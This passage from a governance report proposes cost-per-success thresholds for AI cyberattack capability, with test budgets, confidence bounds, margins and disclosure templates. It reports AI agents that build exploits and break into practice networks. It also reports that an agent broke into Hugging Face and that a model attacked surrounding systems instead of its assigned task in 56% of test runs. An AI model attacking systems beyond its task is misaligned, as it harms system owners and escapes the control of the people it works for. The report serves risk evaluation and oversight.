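A cost-based threshold would require a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards once a particular kind of attacker could afford an attack. Someone has to choose that price, test whether the model can carry out the attack for less, and allow for costs to fall after the test.

### Where cost appears in current rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published rules for managing severe risks from their models. All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum acknowledges that setting thresholds for them can be difficult.

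OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which it could do by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Lack of money could be one of these bottlenecks, but OpenAI does not specify how cheap an attack has to become. The higher threshold, "Critical", includes no cost figure either. Cost appears only in OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale, or for that cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.

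OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers cyber offence but leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. The middle of OpenAI's three cyber tiers resembles "High", but specifies a substantial gain in capability for "small organizations", without stating their budget. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Five thousand attacks that cost their victims $200,000 each would also total $1 billion, although none would come near that threshold alone.

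The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for cyberattacks, which Anthropic assesses in a separate compliance framework with its own capability tiers. The policy does use cost for other risks. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which the policy defines as within a factor of five. For new biological weapons, the policy's example of an attacker is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

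Google DeepMind came closest to a cost-based cyber threshold. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached one threshold if it could cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. A later version refers to expected harm instead.

### From an attacker's budget to a test

Setting and testing a cost-based threshold takes six steps:

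1. Choose the attacker and the class of targets.
2. Choose the stage that counts as a success.
3. Choose the cost per success below which safeguards must change, and set a budget for the test.
4. Measure how often the model succeeds at different spending levels up to that budget.
5. Add margins for better harnesses and falling prices.
6. Compare the chosen cost with the lower bound on the measured cost, not with the average.

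Suppose the attacker is a small criminal group with $20,000, the targets are fully patched server programs, and a success is a working exploit that an automatic check has confirmed. The evaluator sets the threshold at $10,000 per success. At that cost, the group would have an 86% chance of at least one success if it spent its whole budget.

A higher cost reduces the number of successful attacks but does not prevent them all. At $100,000 per success, the same group would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and 500 such groups would average about 100 successes in total.

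If the evaluator spends $30,000 without a success, they can be 95% confident that the expected cost per success exceeds $10,000, by the rule for zero successes given earlier. The evaluator should spread the runs over targets chosen at random from the class, so that the result applies to more than one program.

The length of the runs matters too. The evaluator could buy 3,000 runs at $10 each or 300 at $100 each, but an agent that needs $50 of tokens to succeed would fail every $10 run.

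But long runs alone are not enough. If 300 of them fail, a $100 run has at most about a 1% chance of success. A $10 run is no more likely to succeed, so the failures show only that short runs cost at least $1,000 per success, a bound well below the threshold. To rule out both strategies, the evaluator could combine 300 long runs with 2,700 short ones for $57,000. The first $10 of each long run also counts as a short run, which makes 3,000 short runs in total.

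### What to do when some runs succeed

A model that succeeds during the test may still be below the threshold, but the evaluator then has to spend more to show that it is. The table gives the spending needed for 95% confidence.

| Successes in the test | To show that cost exceeds $10,000 | To show that cost exceeds $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 | $47,000 | $474,000 |
| 2 | $63,000 | $630,000 |
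| 5 | $105,000 | $1.05 million |

If an evaluator spends $30,000 and gets one success, the average cost per success is $30,000, three times the $10,000 threshold. But the 95% lower confidence bound is only about $6,300, so the evaluator cannot rule out a true cost below $10,000. The evaluator also has to fix the spending in advance, because paying for more runs until the result looks safe would clear dangerous models more than 5% of the time.

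Showing that a model has crossed the threshold costs much less. If the model succeeds within the first $513 of spending, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the expected cost of a success is below $10,000. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, at a median cost of $168, so a typical single run would have been enough to show this for that network.

A cautious rule also produces false alarms. The next table compares a $30,000 test that allows no successes with a $105,000 test that allows up to five.

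| True cost per success | Chance of passing the $30,000 test | Chance of passing the $105,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| $20,000 | 22% | 57% |
| $30,000 | 37% | 86% |
| $100,000 | 74% | 99.9% |

Both tests are equally likely to clear a model whose true cost is exactly at the threshold. When the true cost is three times the threshold, the cheaper test fails to clear nearly two thirds of models, while the larger, more expensive test fails to clear only 14%. A developer may save money by paying for the larger test if unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release would cost more than the extra $75,000.

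OpenAI followed a similar rule with Astra but did not set a price. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.

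By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, so its earlier caution had been justified. In OpenAI's tests on 20 recent flaws in the V8 engine, Astra ran the attacker's code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. OpenAI treated this efficiency as part of the increase in capability but gave no cost per success.

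### Margins for better harnesses and lower prices

A test result applies only to the harness tested and the prices that month. Irregular recommends a buffer because attackers may have better agents or may get more out of the same model for less money. Its example is a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and $50 in a year. To include a tenfold margin for the coming year, the evaluator would have to show that the cost now exceeds $100,000, which means spending $300,000 without a success.

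A tenfold margin may be too small. If costs fall sixfold in a year, it leaves room for only a 1.7-fold improvement from a better harness. In Lu and Chen's experiment, changing the harness alone altered the cost per flaw fifteenfold. An evaluator who already uses the best available harness needs less room, but also allowing for a threefold improvement would still raise the margin to 18-fold and the cost of the test to $540,000.

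Frequent testing shortens the period that each margin has to cover. If prices fall sixfold a year and the harness factor is still 1.7, each quarterly test needs a margin of about 2.6 and costs $78,000. Four of these tests cost $313,000, about as much as one yearly test, and the evaluator can adjust to actual price changes.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot withdraw them when costs fall. A two-year margin at the same rates would be a factor of 60, which would raise the test budget to $1.8 million.

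A margin can be hard to verify. For example, an early version of Anthropic's scaling policy mentioned a sixfold buffer for further scaling of its models. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on the policy's history page that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Evaluators can verify the cost of an attack today by spending more, but they can only forecast how much margin to allow for next year.

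Recording tokens as well as dollars lets evaluators update a result when prices change. Suppose the $30,000 test used 6 billion tokens at an average of $5 per million and showed that each success takes at least 2 billion tokens. If the average price fell to 50 cents per million, the lower bound would drop to $1,000, below the $10,000 threshold, without any new runs. A limit set only in tokens would not reflect this change.

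A $300,000 test is large but feasible for a leading developer, since OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost four times as much. GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $11 an hour on Zero Energy, and at that rate 100 agents working in parallel would spend $300,000 in about 11 days. Irregular argues that evaluation spending should be proportional to the damage misuse could cause.

Ament and colleagues spent $100,000 on failed attempts on Chrome, which is close to this scale. If all of that money went to comparable runs, the result would clear GLM-5.3, the model they used, at a $10,000 threshold and current prices, but not with a tenfold margin.

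### Cheaper evidence

Testing becomes too expensive for evaluators when the threshold is set for richer attackers. To show with a tenfold margin that an exploit costs more than $1 million, evaluators would have to spend $30 million without a success. They therefore need evidence from partial progress in failed runs or from easier tasks.

Suppose 100 runs at $100 each produce no exploit, but five of them reach an important intermediate stage. The evaluator saves the state of those five runs and starts 300 continuations from them at $20 each, all of which fail. With 95% confidence overall, a run has at most an 11.3% chance of reaching the stage, and a continuation has at most a 1.2% chance of finishing from there. Multiplying these bounds gives a full attempt at most a 0.14% chance of success, so each success would cost at least about $72,000. The test costs $16,000, while establishing the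 same bound with full runs alone would cost more than $200,000.

This calculation assumes that the attacker must start again after every failure. An attacker who works on a private copy of the program can save progress just as the evaluator did. The costs of the two stages then add instead of multiplying, and the lower bound is about $2,500, with $900 for reaching the stage and $1,600 for finishing. The larger figure therefore suits attacks on a live network where a failure ends the operation, but not building exploits in private.

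The result could also be wrong if the five saved runs were unusually unpromising, or if an attacker could succeed without that stage. Evaluators can reduce the first risk by starting from more saved runs, but they may not know what other routes exist.

Another approach is to extrapolate costs from easier tasks. Suppose a success costs $10 on tasks that take an expert one hour, and the cost multiplies by 2.5 whenever the task length doubles. The cost is then about $156 at eight hours and should be about $980 at 32 hours. If each doubling beyond eight hours instead multiplied the cost by five, a 32-hour task would cost about $3,900. The model might also lack a skill that only the longer task requires, in which case no budget would be enough.

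Extrapolation is more useful as a warning than as proof of safety. A predicted cost of $980 is a good reason to run the full test or add temporary safeguards, but a prediction of $50,000 would not justify clearing the model, because the trend could change and make the actual cost lower.

Evaluators may also not need to test complete attacks if a model fails at something every attack requires. OpenAI uses some evaluations this way. They can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but good results do not establish that it has.

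### Deriving the price from expected harm

The $10,000 line in the example came from an attacker's budget. Regulators could instead start from the amount of harm they are willing to accept. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the nonprofit SaferAI, estimated harm in nine attack scenarios from four factors:

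expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how each would change if the attackers used a model with given scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, another security benchmark. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for the other scenarios. Random sampling from the estimates produced a range of possible harm for each scenario.

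In seven of the nine scenarios, the models available in late 2025 increased the estimated harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. This matters for cost-based thresholds because cheaper attacks can affect several factors at once by attracting more attackers and letting each make more attempts.

If attackers spend a total of W dollars a year, each success costs C and each causes damage D, then the four factors reduce to:

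expected yearly harm = W × D / C

Setting this equal to the largest acceptable harm, H, gives the price for the threshold:

C = W × D / H

Suppose 500 criminal groups each spend $20,000 a year, each success causes $200,000 of damage, and a regulator accepts at most $100 million of damage a year. The threshold is then $10 million × $200,000 / $100 million, or $20,000 per success. If each success caused $1 million of damage, the threshold would rise to $100,000.

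The formula also measures the value of safeguards. If attackers' total spending stays the same, a safeguard that triples their cost per success prevents two thirds of the harm. Murray and colleagues criticize ordinary capability thresholds for providing no way to measure how much a safeguard reduces risk.

But total spending may rise as attacks become more profitable. If the cost halves and attackers double their spending, the harm quadruples. The inputs are also very uncertain. If W and D could each be three times higher or lower than in the example, the threshold could be anywhere from $2,200 to $180,000.

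Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models usually predicted smaller increases in harm than the experts did.

The benchmark scores are also out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on Cybench in the comparison described earlier, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish it from stronger models. Cost per success may be a better input for future risk models because it can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

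### A fixed price or a comparison with existing methods

OpenAI's "net new" test and Google DeepMind's tenfold-reduction threshold are both based on comparing the model with what attackers could already do. The hypothetical cases below show how such a comparison can give a different result from a fixed price threshold.

| Target | Cost by existing methods | Cost with the model | Below $10,000 | At least ten times cheaper |
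|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected program | $2,000 | $1,000 | Yes | No |
| Business software | $80,000 | $6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Hardened phone | $5 million | $300,000 | No | Yes |

A fixed price threshold shows who can afford an attack, and a comparison shows how much the model has changed the attack's price. The neglected program was already cheap to attack, so restricting the model would not protect it much. Attacking the phone is still too expensive for a small group, but a state could now buy about 17 attacks for what one used to cost. In these cases, the comparison catches both of the attacks that the model made much cheaper, while the fixed threshold misses the one on the phone. A developer may still want both tests, because the comparison would miss a fall from $40,000 to $8,000, which puts an attack within a small group's budget.

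The comparison needs a fixed starting date. If evaluators compared each new model with its predecessor, five successive threefold reductions would cut the cost 243-fold without any one of them reaching the tenfold threshold. OpenAI avoids this by suggesting a comparison with tools from 2021, though few people measured the cost of attacks then.

Fuzzing is the easiest baseline to measure, because an evaluator can run a fuzzer and an agent on the same version of a program. But the fuzzer may never find some flaws, and for those the evaluator has only a lower bound on the cost of finding them by fuzzing.

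Comparing a model's cost with a human expert's covers more kinds of attack. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack described earlier, would take an expert about 20 hours, or $3,500 at $175 an hour. A model that succeeded in half of its runs, at $85 each, would cost $170 per success, about a twentieth as much. Expert wages probably understate the model's advantage for criminals, who may struggle to find an expert willing to break the law. As Anthropic's factor of five for AI research suggests, a model that costs somewhat more than a person could still matter, because attackers can run many copies at once.

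### Threats that need a reliability threshold

A dollar threshold does little to limit a state that has plenty of money but only a few attempts at a guarded system. For this threat, an evaluator could set a reliability threshold instead. Suppose the state can try three times and the threshold is a 50% chance of at least one success. Each attempt would then need about a 21% chance of success. Thirteen runs without a success are enough to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, so even at $1,000 per run the test would cost only $13,000.

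Showing that a model is reliable also takes few runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. Nobody was defending that network, though. A reliability test for this threat should include defenders who can detect and stop the agent.

Money also does not limit a model that attacks systems without anyone asking it to. The developer or user pays for its computing, so the number of attacks depends on how many times people run the model and how often it attacks. If it made one unauthorized attack per 100,000 runs, a million runs would produce ten on average.

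After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. For this threat, a threshold should limit how often models attempt such attacks and how likely the attacks are to succeed.

### Developers' incentives and the first success

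A developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold could make its model look expensive by choosing a wasteful harness, stopping runs too early, counting refusals as failures or setting a high list price. Evaluators can counter this by using the lowest cost per success from several harnesses, including one built by an outside group, and by removing the model's refusal behavior before the test. OpenAI already commits to testing with the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

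Developers could also offer a reward to anyone who achieves a verified success below the stated cost. If a developer reports $50,000 per exploit and an outsider repeatedly produces one for $5,000, the threshold should use the lower figure. The reward would have to be large enough to attract skilled people, and the work would have to take place on isolated systems.

List prices are harder to correct because usually only the developer knows what a model costs to run. For an open-weight model, evaluators can use the cheapest hosting price. For a closed model, they could also calculate the cost using the price of a comparable open-weight model, and apply the threshold to the lower of the two results.

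The first success on a new kind of target can matter even if it costs far more than the threshold. If costs fall sixfold each year, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in about 2.6 years. An attacker can also reuse a working exploit against everyone who runs the same software, so a single expensive success may cause widespread harm. Irregular likewise gives special weight to the change from no successes to one.

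A developer could set two levels of response. After the first verified success on a hardened target, at any price, it would increase monitoring and fully measure the cost. It would impose stronger access restrictions if the lower bound on that cost, after applying the margins, fell below the threshold. For targets such as power grids, where one successful attack could be catastrophic, the first success should trigger the stronger restrictions.

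## What an evaluation report should disclose

A dollar threshold can work only if evaluators disclose what their tests cost. They should report the inference compute and dollar cost per finding, along with the number of runs and successes behind those figures. The clearest exception is the cost of attacking a named product, because publishing it could help attackers choose a target.

### What developers and evaluators report now

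Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. When Irregular proposed reporting expected cost per success, it noted that cost figures are usually missing and named two cards as exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the success rate on CyberGym, the average cost of a trial and the average cost of a successful trial. OpenAI's update to its GPT-5.2 card gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

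The text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports token use on cyber tests but gives no dollar amounts for them. The card plots success on ExploitGym against output tokens, with a cap on tokens but not on time. For SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI adds up the tokens from all four attempts at each challenge, including failed ones. OpenAI has a way to estimate dollar amounts, because the card explains beside a virology test how it calculates the cost of using its models, including cached tokens and tool calls.

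OpenAI gives running times for the tests on hardened software. GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours to build a working exploit for a widely used browser, with up to 64 helper agents. It cost about $10 an hour on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network. At that rate, 41 hours would cost about $400 with one agent working at a time and $26,000 with 64. Many individuals could afford the first sum, but the small criminal group with $20,000 could not afford the second.

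OpenAI's card also quantifies Irregular's cost comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting that Astra cost roughly one third as much per successful solution. Neither company gives the dollar amounts or makes clear whether the ratio includes failed runs.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarizes the cyber results by comparing the models' performance with that of earlier ones. Anthropic's separate account of ExploitBench gives more detail on the method, including the turn limit and the number of trials. Anthropic also gave all the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results and published the average cost per run.

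Of these recent tests, AISI's have the most complete public cost figures. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, they include the number of runs and the median time, tokens and cost. AISI expects to test models from other developers, and similar figures for those models would allow direct cost comparisons.

News coverage may emphasize the lowest cost even when a median is available. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) opens with the quickest run, which cost an estimated $50, less than a third of the $168 median.

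### How disclosure helps

Scores that look comparable may come from different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gives full credit for an ExploitBench flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, whereas the benchmark's published results used three. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would succeed on 49% of flaws with three attempts and 67% with five. Readers can allow for this difference if the report states the number of attempts and the total cost.

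Disclosing the token budget also helps readers recognize when a small budget caused a low score. From the score alone, they cannot tell whether the model had reached its limit or the budget had run out. AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with budgets above 100 million tokens. It also cites a software test in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

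Developers' threat models depend on cost. OpenAI writes that it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for several catastrophic attacks, and that it considers both small operations and well-resourced attackers. Outsiders cannot check a conclusion about small operations without knowing roughly what an attack costs.

Evaluators in other fields already publish scores and costs together. Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, found that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Sol on its coding index at about the same cost. A company can use these figures to compare coding assistants' value for money, but a hospital estimating its risk of attack often has no equivalent figures for vulnerability discovery.

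### Objections to publishing costs

Attackers could use published costs to choose targets. Suppose an exploit for one of ten products costs $1,000 on average, and the model cannot exploit the other nine. An attacker who does not know which product is weak, and divides the money evenly among all ten in small runs, spends $10,000 on average before succeeding. Naming the weak product would cut that to $1,000. Publishing only the group average of $10,000 per success would not help the attacker choose.

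Evaluators can publish costs by class of target and withhold the figures for individual products until developers have fixed the flaws. OpenAI already withholds product names and detailed configurations when it reports tests on software that may still be unpatched.

Attackers might learn even from a published average that a type of attack is worth trying. But if the model is on general sale, they could learn the same thing by running it themselves, and if they have no access to it, they cannot act on the figure. The risk from publishing is greatest just before the model's release, but defenders also most need a warning then.

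Token prices are unstable and may include subsidies. They can even differ for the same model on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a fast mode at twice the standard price per token, so a run that costs $200 in standard mode would cost $400 in fast mode for the same tokens. Evaluators can state the price, mode and date, and publish token counts so that readers can update the cost.

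Commercial secrecy only partly limits what evaluators can disclose about cost. pwnkit notes that some evaluators pay privately negotiated prices, which other groups cannot reproduce. These evaluators could instead report what the tokens would have cost at list prices. This would not reveal what the developer pays to run the model. Outsiders would struggle to calculate that from token counts, because developers often keep the size and design of their models secret, as *Behold Mythos!* reports of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

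A figure that looks precise can be based on only one or two successes, so evaluators should publish the number of successes and a 95% interval. If the interval is very wide, they could report only the range.

An evaluator with little money can still state what their runs cost and whether the score was rising when they stopped. Requiring long runs, however, could stop smaller groups from publishing. At the average of about $2.30 per million tokens on Zero Energy, a run of 1 billion tokens would cost $2,300, and a hundred such runs would cost $230,000. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

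Developers could also report costs confidentially, to governments or to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Confidential reporting would suit figures for named products, private prices and full transcripts. ExploitBench provides a small example of outsiders checking results from transcripts, through an arrangement with Anthropic. OpenAI similarly publishes a summary of its safeguards report and keeps the full version, parts of which could help attackers, internal.

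Confidential reporting alone would exclude many people who need the figures. A company that does not know attacks have become cheaper may patch too slowly, and independent researchers cannot correct errors in unpublished calculations. Evaluators should publish total costs and successes for each class of target, and share the sensitive details confidentially.

### Why reports need both tokens and dollars

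Token counts measure how much text a model processed to reach a result, but readers also need the dollar cost to judge who could pay for it. For example, Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench challenges in four attempts, while Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, or about 17% as many per solved challenge. But OpenAI lists Astra at two and a half times Sol's price, so the saving in money is smaller.

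| Astra's cost as a share of Sol's | If tokens cost the same | At OpenAI's list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per solved SRE-Bench challenge | 17% | 43% |
| Irregular's estimate per successful solution | 33% | 83% |

The first column better measures technical progress, while the second is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. On Irregular's tests, Astra's threefold advantage in the first column shrinks to a saving of about 17% in the second. The SRE-Bench row leaves out input tokens, and including them could change the result.

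Readers can also use token counts to update a cost when prices change, but only if evaluators break the counts down by type. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, two different runs would both match the Zero Energy medians of 73.1 million tokens and $168. One might use 67 million cached input tokens, 5.1 million fresh input tokens and 1 million output tokens. The other might use 70.6 million cached, 0.7 million fresh and 1.8 million output. If OpenAI halved the price of output tokens, the first run would cost $143 and the second $123.

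### A reporting template

The table applies a short template to pwnkit's test of its own agent on XBOW, a set of 104 practice targets with hidden flags. pwnkit published more cost details than most evaluators, but there are still some gaps.

| Item | pwnkit's test |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | GPT-5.4, bought through Microsoft's Azure service, in pwnkit's own agent |
| Targets | 95 of the 104 challenges |
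| Stage of finding | Captured flag, which proves a successful break-in |
| Runs | Unclear (see below) |
| Budget cap | $5.00, but unclear whether per run or per challenge |
| Tokens | Logged by type for each run, but no totals in the post |
| Prices and date | $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, May 2026 |
| Total spend | $483.75 |
| Successes | 93 |
| Cost per success | $5.20 |
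| 95% interval | 92.6% to 99.7% for the share of challenges solved; not enough data for the cost |
| Still rising at the cap? | Not stated, but only two challenges remained unsolved |
| Human help | None mentioned |

The number of runs is unclear because the published details conflict. Three retries per challenge would allow at most 380 runs, but the stated cost of $0.48 per run implies about 1,000. If the $5 cap applied to each challenge, the 95 challenges would have cost at most $475, which is less than the reported total. The cap may apply to each run instead, or the agent may sometimes exceed it.

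These conflicts prevent readers from working out how often a single run succeeds, which matters to an attacker who can try only once. They do not affect the figure of $5.20 per flag, but that figure applies only to small practice targets. A scan of a real codebase would use 5 to 20 times as many tokens, by pwnkit's estimate.

Evaluators should also explain how they count unfinished runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's 12th run on Zero Energy. If AISI leaves that run out, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a success rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. If AISI counts it as a failure, the lower bound falls to 66%. Leaving the run out is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with the model, but readers need to know that it was left out.

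An evaluation report should disclose human help beyond hints, such as checking the model's results. In OpenAI's browser test, experts gave Astra no ideas about how to attack. But they found that its first successful exploit, after 29 hours, worked against a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, and they asked Astra to adapt it to the official release. That took another 12 hours. An attacker without such experts might not have noticed the problem.

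A model can also succeed by recalling known flaws. Astra achieved a full score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different published flaw it remembered. The cost of that success is a poor estimate of the cost of exploiting a flaw the model has never seen.

Developers who cannot complete the template for every test could start with the ones that affect their decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already separates the evaluations that informed its assessment of Critical cyber capability from those it includes only for information.
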